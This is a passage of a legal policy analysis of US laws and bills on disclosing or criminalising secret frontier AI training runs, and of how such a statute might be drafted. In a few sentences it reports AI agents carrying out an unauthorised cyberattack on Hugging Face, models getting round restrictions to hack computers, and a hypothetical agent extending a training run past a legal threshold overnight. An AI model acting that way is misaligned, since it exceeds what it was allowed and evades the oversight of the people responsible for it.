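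For about fifteen months, federal policy required notice of large runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. A company using more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected that work from theft, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The order would have covered the imagined company before its run began, whether or not it meant to release the model.

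The order rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, under section 705 of the Act. That section lets the government gather information from industry, and wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If it had, a company that deliberately hid a run above 10^26 FLOP could have faced prosecution. The revocation left open whether a law written for defence production can support routine reporting on commercial AI.

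The revocation did not repeal the statute, so a president could issue a similar order without a new AI law if section 705 were still in force. Congress renews that section for limited periods.

CSIS traces the Trump administration's growing concern about powerful AI models to April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme, in which companies can give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Companies that have not agreed to take part don't have to tell the center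 about their models.

On 12 June the government also used compulsion, issuing an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. The directive suspended two leading models for most of the world without a new Act of Congress. Export controls can also apply within a company, because US rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. If foreign engineers worked on the imagined company's model, a similar directive could force the company to deny them access.

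Wilful breach of the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, can bring up to 20 years in prison. The offence would be giving foreigners access to a model the government had placed under control, so training a model in secret with American staff on American chips would not break that rule. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but officials would first need some reason to ask.

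### What no law reaches

The imagined company could therefore comply with all these laws without ever announcing its run. It would register in two states, follow its published framework and submit its quarterly summaries. Officials who read the summaries carefully might work out that a new model existed, but they could not be sure of its size.

A company with less revenue could stay hidden more easily. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing, because it intends to keep its model to itself until it has built something much more powerful. It can afford a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but with revenue below $500 million it isn't a large frontier developer, so it does not have to register in New York or Illinois, publish a framework or send summaries of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty sections in all three states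 apply only to large developers. The revenue test protects small firms from paperwork and may be a reasonable sign of size for companies that sell their models, but it is a poor one for a company that plans not to sell.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and the Illinois registration duty has a similar limit, so a company with its staff and chips elsewhere might avoid both registers. No one else has to report the run on its behalf. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. CSIS notes that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

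These laws mostly do not cover government projects. The state laws do not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A classified project like those discussed earlier would not have to appear on any of the registers.

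None of the four laws makes it a crime to fail to disclose a training run. The fines in Europe are administrative, and the penalties in the states are civil. Lying to a federal agency about a run could be a crime under the general law on false statements, which also covers deliberately concealing important facts. But American courts have generally treated silence as concealment only where the person had a legal duty to speak, and no federal law now imposes a duty to report a training run. If Congress created such a duty, a company that schemed to hide a run from the agency might face criminal charges under the false-statements law, even if the new statute contained only civil penalties.

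## Which bills would punish unlicensed or undeclared training?

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would go further. One of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Casar, could send executives to prison for training an advanced model without federal permission. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and introduced it on 23 September. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also pushing for it, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

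### A ban, a pause and then permits

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, but its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the plan, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A model that did a wide range of office work about as well as a competent employee might have met the earlier description but would not meet the later one.

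Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it can disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) points out that a system could pass this second test without passing the first. His example is a model that is not generally clever but can design a pathogen.

The bill would also restrict some abilities that fall short of superintelligence. In the release, Casar mentions the capacity to develop biochemical weapons and the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". According to Ganglani, the bill treats systems that can improve themselves as "precursors" of superintelligence. He warns that self-improvement is a matter of degree, since automatically searching for better training settings is already a weak form of it.

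Critics disagree about whether any existing model would be illegal. Ganglani thinks nothing on the market meets the definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Both could be right if Ganglani means superintelligence itself and Reason means the lesser abilities the bill would also ban. The sponsors' release claims that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and automate AI research. It also lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the abilities that a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would make developers remove, and OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack on Hugging Face in July.

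The bill would pause other advanced AI until the department was running and had written its safety rules. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model and separate approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

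The sponsors' summaries do not give a compute threshold for "advanced". The News International reports that the department's secretary would have exclusive authority to set and update the criteria, through what it calls an "adaptable and rolling threshold". That would let the government adjust the criteria as the technology changes, but the pause is meant to start before there is a secretary to set them. Unless the bill contains an interim threshold, developers would not know at first which training runs they had to stop.

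If the bill had become law before the imagined company began its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run counted as advanced, the company could not have started it during the pause. After the pause, it would have had to apply for authorisation, and so tell the department about the run, before training began. None of the existing laws clearly requires disclosure that early, and keeping the model in-house would not have exempted the company.

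### Twenty years for what?

According to the sponsors' summary, anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions would face penalties. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which Ganglani describes as a court order dissolving the business. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide.

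Tom's Guide is more specific about who could go to prison, naming "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who break the law recklessly. In American criminal law, people generally act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it. If an engineer warned a chief executive that the next run would probably exceed the threshold, and the executive told the team to start without checking, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the executive knew the run was illegal. The engineer who carried out the instruction might not count as a decision-maker, but could still face a ten-year ban from the industry that the News International reports for individual employees. The sponsors' summaries do not mention this ban, so it is less certain than the prison term.

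Sanders and Casar say the 20-year maximum sentence is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some federal nuclear offences do carry that maximum, but the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for making a nuclear weapon without authority.

As the sponsors' summaries and the press accounts describe the bill, the crime is to develop a banned system, or to develop an advanced one during the pause or without authorisation. They don't describe a separate offence of hiding a training run, so a company that announced an unauthorised run would be as guilty as one that hid it, and an authorised company could keep its project out of the news.

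Secrecy would still matter in practice. The word "circumvent" could apply to a company that divided a run among subsidiaries to keep each part under the threshold. Efforts to hide a run would also help a prosecutor show that executives knew they were taking a risk. And a company would have to reveal its plans to get authorisation, so anyone who trained an advanced model in secret from the department would be training it without authorisation.

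The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic majority. The Los Angeles Times reports that current employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

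### A federal register

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a milder law, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 22 July 2026 text would let developers train without permission, but they would have to disclose information and submit to outside checks. Developers with more revenue and spending would have more duties.

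As in the state laws, every tier requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model at deployment; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
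| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a federally licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

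The imagined company, with revenue of $2 billion a year, would meet the revenue test for a large developer. With steady sales, it would have taken in $6 billion over three years, so it would be a very large developer if it had also spent $10 billion on AI.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement, and the public list of companies that had filed one, would resemble those in New York and Illinois. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has owned that much in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it would only have to name owners of 50 per cent or more, and often there would be none. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, and sooner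 if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or if the information changes materially.

These rules would show who is behind a laboratory, which matters to anyone worried that a few people might gain sole use of a powerful system. Like the state registers, they would not show what the laboratory is training.

A new developer would also have time to train before it had to register, because the duty applies only 90 days after a company first qualifies as large. Suppose the Act had been in force for over a year and the imagined company was training its first frontier model. If it qualified when the run began on 1 December, it would have to register by about 1 March, with a month of training left. But unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act does not mention intent. It covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that *was* trained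 with more than 10^26 operations. The company could argue that it did not qualify until the run passed that threshold on about 10 January. Registration would then be due around 10 April, after training had ended.

Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York or Illinois. That comes to $3.65 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the imagined company's revenue. The government would not have to prove that the company meant to break the rule.

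The government might be able to seek a much larger penalty, because another clause sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of the section of the Act that contains the registration rule, and counts each day as a new violation. Courts usually apply a specific penalty over a general one, so $10,000 is more likely, but a prosecutor could argue for the higher figure. The attorney general could also seek an injunction ordering an unregistered developer to stop work on its model until it registers, which would probably worry the company more than the daily penalty.

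All the penalties in this section are civil, though a company that schemed to stay off the register might also face prosecution under the general law on false statements.

The independent verifier would learn far more about undeclared models than the register would show. It must assess the risks of a very large developer's internal use of models as well as its releases, and the developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the developer withholds something important, the verifier must describe how that limited its review in a report sent to the government and the company at the same time. But these requirements apply only to the biggest companies, which officials already know about.

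The incident rule is broader than California's rule because loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt. This would make the Hugging Face attack much easier to classify as a reportable incident. Developers have 72 hours to report, starting when they have good reason to believe an incident has happened. If the breach of Australia's Medicare portal had qualified, OpenAI would have had to tell the US government by 15 August at the latest, nearly four weeks before it told the Australian government.

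The Act also lets a developer delay its public report on a model if it supplies the model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, perhaps to an intelligence agency. The developer must still send the report to the Commerce Department by the time the customer gets access.

### The laboratory with no revenue

The state laws' revenue test misses a start-up that has $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell. A spending test seems the obvious way to reach it. If the start-up had spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years, that would be twice the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer.

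But a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. The start-up has no revenue, so it would not be a large developer even if it spent $50 billion. The spending test narrows the group of companies covered, because it excludes those that have the revenue but have spent less than $1 billion. To cover a laboratory that sells nothing, Congress would have to let a developer qualify by meeting either test.

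The FRONTIER Act is still harder to avoid than the state laws, because $50 million over three years is very little revenue. Selling early access to a few large customers might be enough to exceed that amount. Interest alone might also be enough, since $3 billion in the bank at 4 per cent would earn the start-up $120 million in a year. But the Act does not define "gross revenues", and accountants often list interest separately from sales, so the start-up could argue that interest doesn't count.

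An affiliate's revenue could also bring a laboratory over the revenue threshold. If a profitable technology company set up a separate laboratory to work in private, the parent's revenue should count. But the definition of an affiliate covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so a parent that owned the laboratory directly might not qualify. This is presumably a mistake, since direct ownership is the most common kind.

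Even outside the large tier, the start-up would have to report critical safety incidents, as under the state laws, but here it could owe up to $1 million a day if it didn't. It would have nothing to report as long as nothing went wrong and it released nothing.

The Commerce Department could not close this gap by regulation, because the Act lets it raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute.

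### Bills that control release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a system without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum and no prison term.

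The bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. Officials could therefore argue that a company must join the programme when its run begins, so a company that stayed silent would be in breach while still training. But the bill does not explicitly require developers to announce a run, and officials can request documents only from developers they know about. The bill has not become law.

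The senators' bill and the FRONTIER Act both resemble an earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

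Before releasing a model, the developer had to run the office's test, submit the results and give written notice. The office could then begin a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For any other breach, the office could impose a fine of up to $1 million a day without having to prove intent.

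A developer that released a model without ever giving notice would have risked only the fines, while one that gave notice, was refused and released the same model anyway would have risked prison. The office could prohibit a model only after a review, which began with the developer's notice, so a developer that never gave notice had no prohibition to break.

The imagined company, which never releases its model, would not have faced the prison term, because S. 5616 defined deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. It might have escaped the fines too. The bill would have required developers to follow the office's testing and security standards during training and to report on their compliance, which would have revealed the run. But it covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". The company could have said that its model had no users yet, at least until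 its own engineers in California began to rely on it.

S. 5616 would have made undeclared runs easier to find by placing duties on people other than the developer. Owners of the largest data centres would have had to report each site's location. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. Companies that sold advanced chips or rented out computing power would have had to check the identity of their foreign customers and report suspicious ones. The office would have known where somebody could carry out a very large run, even if nobody had declared one.

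### The licensing plans of 2024

Two proposals from outside Congress in 2024 would have controlled training itself. One was an action plan that Gladstone AI, a consultancy, wrote under a State Department contract and published in March. It recommended that Congress ban training models above a compute limit set by a new federal agency. Developers between that limit and a lower one would need the agency's permission to train and release their models. The plan also urged the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

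In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill with a similar structure. A new agency would sort AI systems by how dangerous they were likely to be, and developers of the more dangerous ones would need a permit before training them. The bill provided for both criminal and civil penalties.

Both plans were based on the idea that a government should decide whether a training run was safe enough to begin. Romney and his colleagues left that decision out of S. 5616, and the Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act also omit it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act restores it after an initial pause.

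### The bills compared

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Superintelligence, certain dangerous abilities, or "advanced AI" under criteria the secretary sets | More than 10^26 operations; to register, also revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, if US users can access the model |
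| Main duty | Get authorisation to develop and approval to deploy | Register the company and its owners | Take part in federal testing | Test the model and give notice before release |
| Forbidden act | Developing superintelligence at all, or advanced AI during the pause or without authorisation | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model while unregistered | Releasing a model without taking part | Releasing a model the office has prohibited |
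| Required state of mind | Recklessness, for individuals | None for failing to register | None | Knowledge for prison, none for fines |
| Who is liable | Companies, their decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals | The developer | The developer, or whoever releases the model | Any person or company that breaks the rules |
| Highest penalty | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | $10,000 a day for not registering; $1 million a day for most other breaches of the same section | At least $1 million a day, with no maximum | 10 years in prison; $1 million a day |
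| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | Not enacted; text dated 22 July 2026 | Not enacted | Lapsed in January 2025 |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to making secret training a crime. Once the pause ended, a company could not lawfully train an advanced model without first telling the department, and executives who went ahead anyway could go to prison. But the act is much broader than a ban on secrecy, since an unauthorised run would be illegal even if the company disclosed it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to a simple disclosure rule because a company can comply by filing a form, but the form does not mention training runs. No bill in the table would leave developers free to train very large models but make it a crime to hide a run.

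## How would a crime of secret training have to be drafted?

To punish hidden training runs but not declared ones, a legislature would have to specify the forbidden act, the threshold, what the defendant must have known, who is liable, the defences and the penalty. Congress has made similar choices in laws against disguising cash payments, lying to agencies, signing false company accounts and running nuclear plants without a licence.

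### The act

A legislature that wants to keep a type of AI system from existing could make training it a crime. Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, from December 2025, would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or act as a companion, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. A Class A felony in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. A ban on secret training would allow the training but punish developers who fail to disclose it, so the drafters must decide when that failure becomes a crime.

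If the crime is starting a run without notice, the authority should hear of each run before it begins. But a run has used hardly any compute on its first day, so the charge depends on how much the company intended to use. California's SB 53 already relies on intention, with the words "has used, or intends to use" in Counsel Stack's copy. A company that sincerely planned a small run and later extended it would not have broken this rule. To cover that case, the statute must also forbid continuing past the threshold without notice. Chip logs can show when a run crossed the threshold, but the authority would hear of it late, 40 days into training for the imagined company.

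A narrower law would punish only active concealment, such as renting chips through a shell company or handing an inspector a doctored log. It would miss a company that files nothing. To close that gap, the statute could require large developers to file a quarterly return that lists their training runs above the threshold or declares that there were none. A company with a hidden run would then have to lie in writing. Under the general law on false statements, knowingly and wilfully lying to a federal agency about something important can bring up to five years in prison. The case is easiest to prove when the agency has asked a precise question and the prosecutor can compare the written answer with the facts.

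Under a permit system, departing from the permit's terms would also be an offence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on how the US approves aircraft designs, would require a company to apply before training and submit a timeline, details of the model, estimates of how its abilities will develop and proof of security measures. A company that had permission for 2 × 10^26 FLOP but used 4 × 10^26 would be as guilty as one that never applied.

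The statute also must say how long the offence lasts. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a man who failed to register for military service committed the crime once, when the deadline passed, and that it was too late to charge him. Unless Congress wrote that the duty continues until the company files, prosecutors could be unable to bring charges over a training run that stayed hidden for five years.

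### The threshold

Suppose a company trains the same model in three separate runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. Each run is well below a threshold of 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. Whether the company must give notice depends on the aggregation rule, which specifies what training to add together.

| Aggregation rule | Compute that counts | Notice due? |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run only | 4 × 10^25 | No |
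| Later training, but only on a model already above 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| All training of the model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Original training, plus later training if it exceeds 15 per cent of the original | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill counted only the "final training run", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *RTFB*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably have missed the three runs as well. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, read it as counting fine-tuning only when the starting model was already over the threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would catch the three runs because both count later training. The FRONTIER Act, in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, also counts any "other substantial modification".

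Even under a rule that counts everything, the date of the offence depends on the company's plans. The total passes 10^26 halfway through the third run. But if the law covers intention and the company planned all three runs from the outset, it should have given notice before the first.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose the 15 per cent rule because developers constantly make small adjustments that use little compute and add little ability. They derive the figure from a scaling law. A 2 per cent fall in a model's prediction error is about the smallest that can be distinguished from noise, and achieving it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the compute. They round the extra 14.4 per cent up to 15. As they say, the rule has to apply to later training in total. If it compared each step only with the model as it then stood, a company could go from 4 × 10^25 to 10^26 in seven steps of 14 per cent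 without any of them counting.

This kind of cut-off matters most for models already over the threshold. Without one, a student who spends a few dollars adjusting a large downloaded model might have to notify the government. SB 53 avoids this in another way, by covering only a person who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of compute on the model.

Engineers also need to know which operations count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether compute counts twice when a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, whether failed experiments count, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers seven principles for this accounting. A regulator could settle such questions in guidance as they arose, but a defendant charged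 under a criminal statute could use any that remained open as a defence.

Counting only the compute used to train one model leaves out the compute used to train any model that taught it. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces examples from which a smaller "student" model learns. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to ten times. They describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. The developer would avoid a law that applies on release, but not a ban on secret training, because training the teacher required notice.

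A teacher slightly below the threshold is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold tenfold for students, from 10^26 to 10^25, but they concede that the estimated saving in compute comes from experiments not designed to measure it. A court would also have to decide how much a model must learn from another to count as its student, because developers routinely include text from other models in their training data. For model expansion, in which engineers add new parameters to a trained model and train it further, the estimated saving is 20 to 76 per cent, and the proposed threshold is 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25.

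Developers can also get more out of a model by using more compute each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer can make up for training with about 100 times less compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra compute per answer as if it were training compute. That fits poorly in a crime of secret training, because nobody is training the model when it answers, and the person who chooses the longer answer may be a customer. Duties that apply to using a model, such as incident reporting, fit the problem better.

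Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. If improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's policy advisers that compute thresholds could go out of date in this way, but added that governments manage with imperfect numerical thresholds in every other field. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to the opposite problem, that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

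An agency could update the threshold faster than Congress could, but defendants might argue that only Congress can define a crime. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned the attorney general's power to ban new drugs temporarily. But Congress had closely limited that power, and the Court did not decide whether criminal rules always need such close limits. The Constitution also forbids retroactive punishment, so a lower threshold could apply only to conduct after the change.

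### Runs or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would report regularly on everything it was training or using, including the three linked runs, so nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

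The start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales, which escapes the revenue tests in the state laws, would be covered once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. But a company with a budget of $300 million could carry out all three linked runs and stay far below that threshold, since Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at roughly $100 million.

Companies might also spread their spending across several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts can already deal with this by disregarding sham companies, treating related firms as one employer under labour law, or applying the tests of common control used in banking. They add that so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. That is less reassuring for a secrecy law, which is most needed for companies that officials do not know are at the frontier.

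The choice of measure matters too. A draft statute by Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, counted across affiliates under common control. A developer that keeps its model to itself would never reach that threshold.

A statute could combine the two approaches, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to hybrids. Companies above a spending threshold would report all their large runs, and anyone else would give notice of any single model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute would still need an aggregation rule, but only for companies outside the regular reporting system.

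### What the defendant knew

Prosecution is easiest if the statute requires no proof of the defendant's state of mind, but then honest mistakes become crimes. Suppose engineers plan a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the assumption that their chips will reach 40 per cent of full speed. If the chips reach 50 per cent and the run lasts as long as planned, it will use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company will have crossed the threshold unintentionally.

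Requiring prosecutors to prove too much knowledge also causes problems. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting up a payment to avoid the report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with $100,000 in cash had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant split the payments to avoid the report.

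A similar clause for AI would forbid dividing or disguising training to avoid giving notice. It would cover arrangements that the aggregation rule does not, such as three unrelated firms that each carry out one stage. An email telling all three to stay under 10^26 might be enough to convict. But people also split up deposits and training runs for innocent reasons. The government seized money from small businesses that had deposited lawful earnings in modest amounts, until the tax authority changed its policy in 2014 and Congress limited the seizures in 2019. Engineers often stop and restart training, so a pattern of short runs should not prove guilt without other evidence.

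A recklessness standard is a middle course. It would cover an executive who suspects that a training run is over the threshold and tells the staff not to work out the total, but not engineers whose run went over because their chips ran faster than expected.

Each of these tests assumes that a person made the decision. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" is the guilty knowledge a crime requires) urges legislatures to decide in advance how to treat cases in which AI agents act. If an agent extended a training run past the threshold overnight, perhaps nobody at the company would know. A civil duty to limit how much compute agents can use would be more practical than trying to find someone with a guilty mind.

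### Who is liable

Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The person in charge is harder to convict, because they can claim that nobody told them about the crime.

Congress tried to remove that excuse after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. An AI law could likewise require a named officer to sign the quarterly return on training runs, which would give that officer a strong reason to ask questions before signing.

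The signature would not prove what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to accounting fraud and testified against him. He denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Courts have sometimes convicted executives without proof of knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He paid only a small fine, and a long prison sentence would be much harder to justify on that basis.

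If junior engineers were liable, prosecutors could offer them leniency in return for testimony. But engineers who had already worked on a secret run would also have a reason to keep quiet about it. Immunity for employees who come forward would reduce that incentive. Suppliers raise a similar problem, because a cloud company may know how many chips a customer is using but not what for. Most suppliers would not risk prosecution if the criminal law covered only those that knowingly helped to hide a run.

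### Defences

The most important defence is that the company honestly estimated that its model would fall below the legal threshold. A version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, let developers determine before training began whether a model qualified for an exemption from some duties. A secrecy law could protect a company that made a written estimate in good faith, as long as it gave notice within, say, a week of learning that the estimate was wrong. The drafters could also require notice above 5 × 10^25 FLOP and reserve criminal charges for models above 10^26 FLOP. A company that failed to give notice because it underestimated its training compute by a factor of two would then face a civil penalty at worst.

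A company that confesses before any investigation starts could escape prosecution, as the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can under US antitrust policy. Some companies would exploit this by waiting until discovery looked likely, but the authority would still hear about runs it might otherwise have missed. A company that followed written advice from the regulator should also have a defence. A company should not be able to defend itself by showing that the model turned out to be harmless, because neither it nor the government could have been sure of that when the run began.

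### The argument over prison

Fines deter only if the expected fine exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden run is worth $3 billion to a company and the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine would have to be more than $12 billion. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* argues that the Risk Evaluation Act's minimum fine of $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies and probably stop them treating fines as a business cost. Over the imagined company's four-month run, that minimum comes to $121 million. Unless the fine kept growing after the run ended or a court went well above the minimum, a company that spends billions on a run could afford it, but it could not absorb a prison sentence as a business cost.

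But that calculation uses the full value of the model, and a company that can train lawfully by filing a confidential notice can get most of that value without secrecy. Hiding the run would gain it little, perhaps only freedom from questions and a lower risk of leaks, so a moderate fine might be enough. Under a pause or a permit system, a company might hide a run because the government would have stopped it, and the gain could be worth billions. The case for long sentences is therefore much stronger for bans and permits than for a duty to notify.

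The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act draw a comparison with unlicensed nuclear work. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who wilfully operates a reactor without a licence can go to prison for up to 10 years even if nobody is hurt. Lawyers call this kind of crime an endangerment offence. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* weighs new endangerment offences for AI against the doctrine of "permissible risk", under which the law tolerates some danger from useful activities. A law against secret training could use both ideas by treating a declared training run as a permissible risk and a hidden one as a crime.

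The nuclear comparison is less helpful for deciding how to prove the crime. A private company has almost no innocent reason to hold weapons-grade uranium, so possession is strong evidence of a crime. But ordinary data centres are full of AI chips, and a finished model carries no record of how much compute was used to train it. An AI law would therefore have to make developers keep training logs. Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency is already punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Nuclear laws also don't show that the threat of prison deters people, because bomb materials are so hard to get that few people could break those laws anyway. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence, though most of that research concerns ordinary crime rather than crimes by executives.

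The strongest objection to prison sentences is that people could be jailed under vague rules. Courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give fair warning of what it forbids. A definition based on matching human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as in the early summary by Sanders and Casar, is open to that challenge. Senator Hawley's bill on AI work in China was worded so loosely that, as Tech.co's *No, Using DeepSeek Won't Land You in Jail… Yet* observes, typing a single prompt into DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, might arguably have counted as aiding AI development there. A compute threshold is far clearer, provided the statute also specifies how to measure compute.

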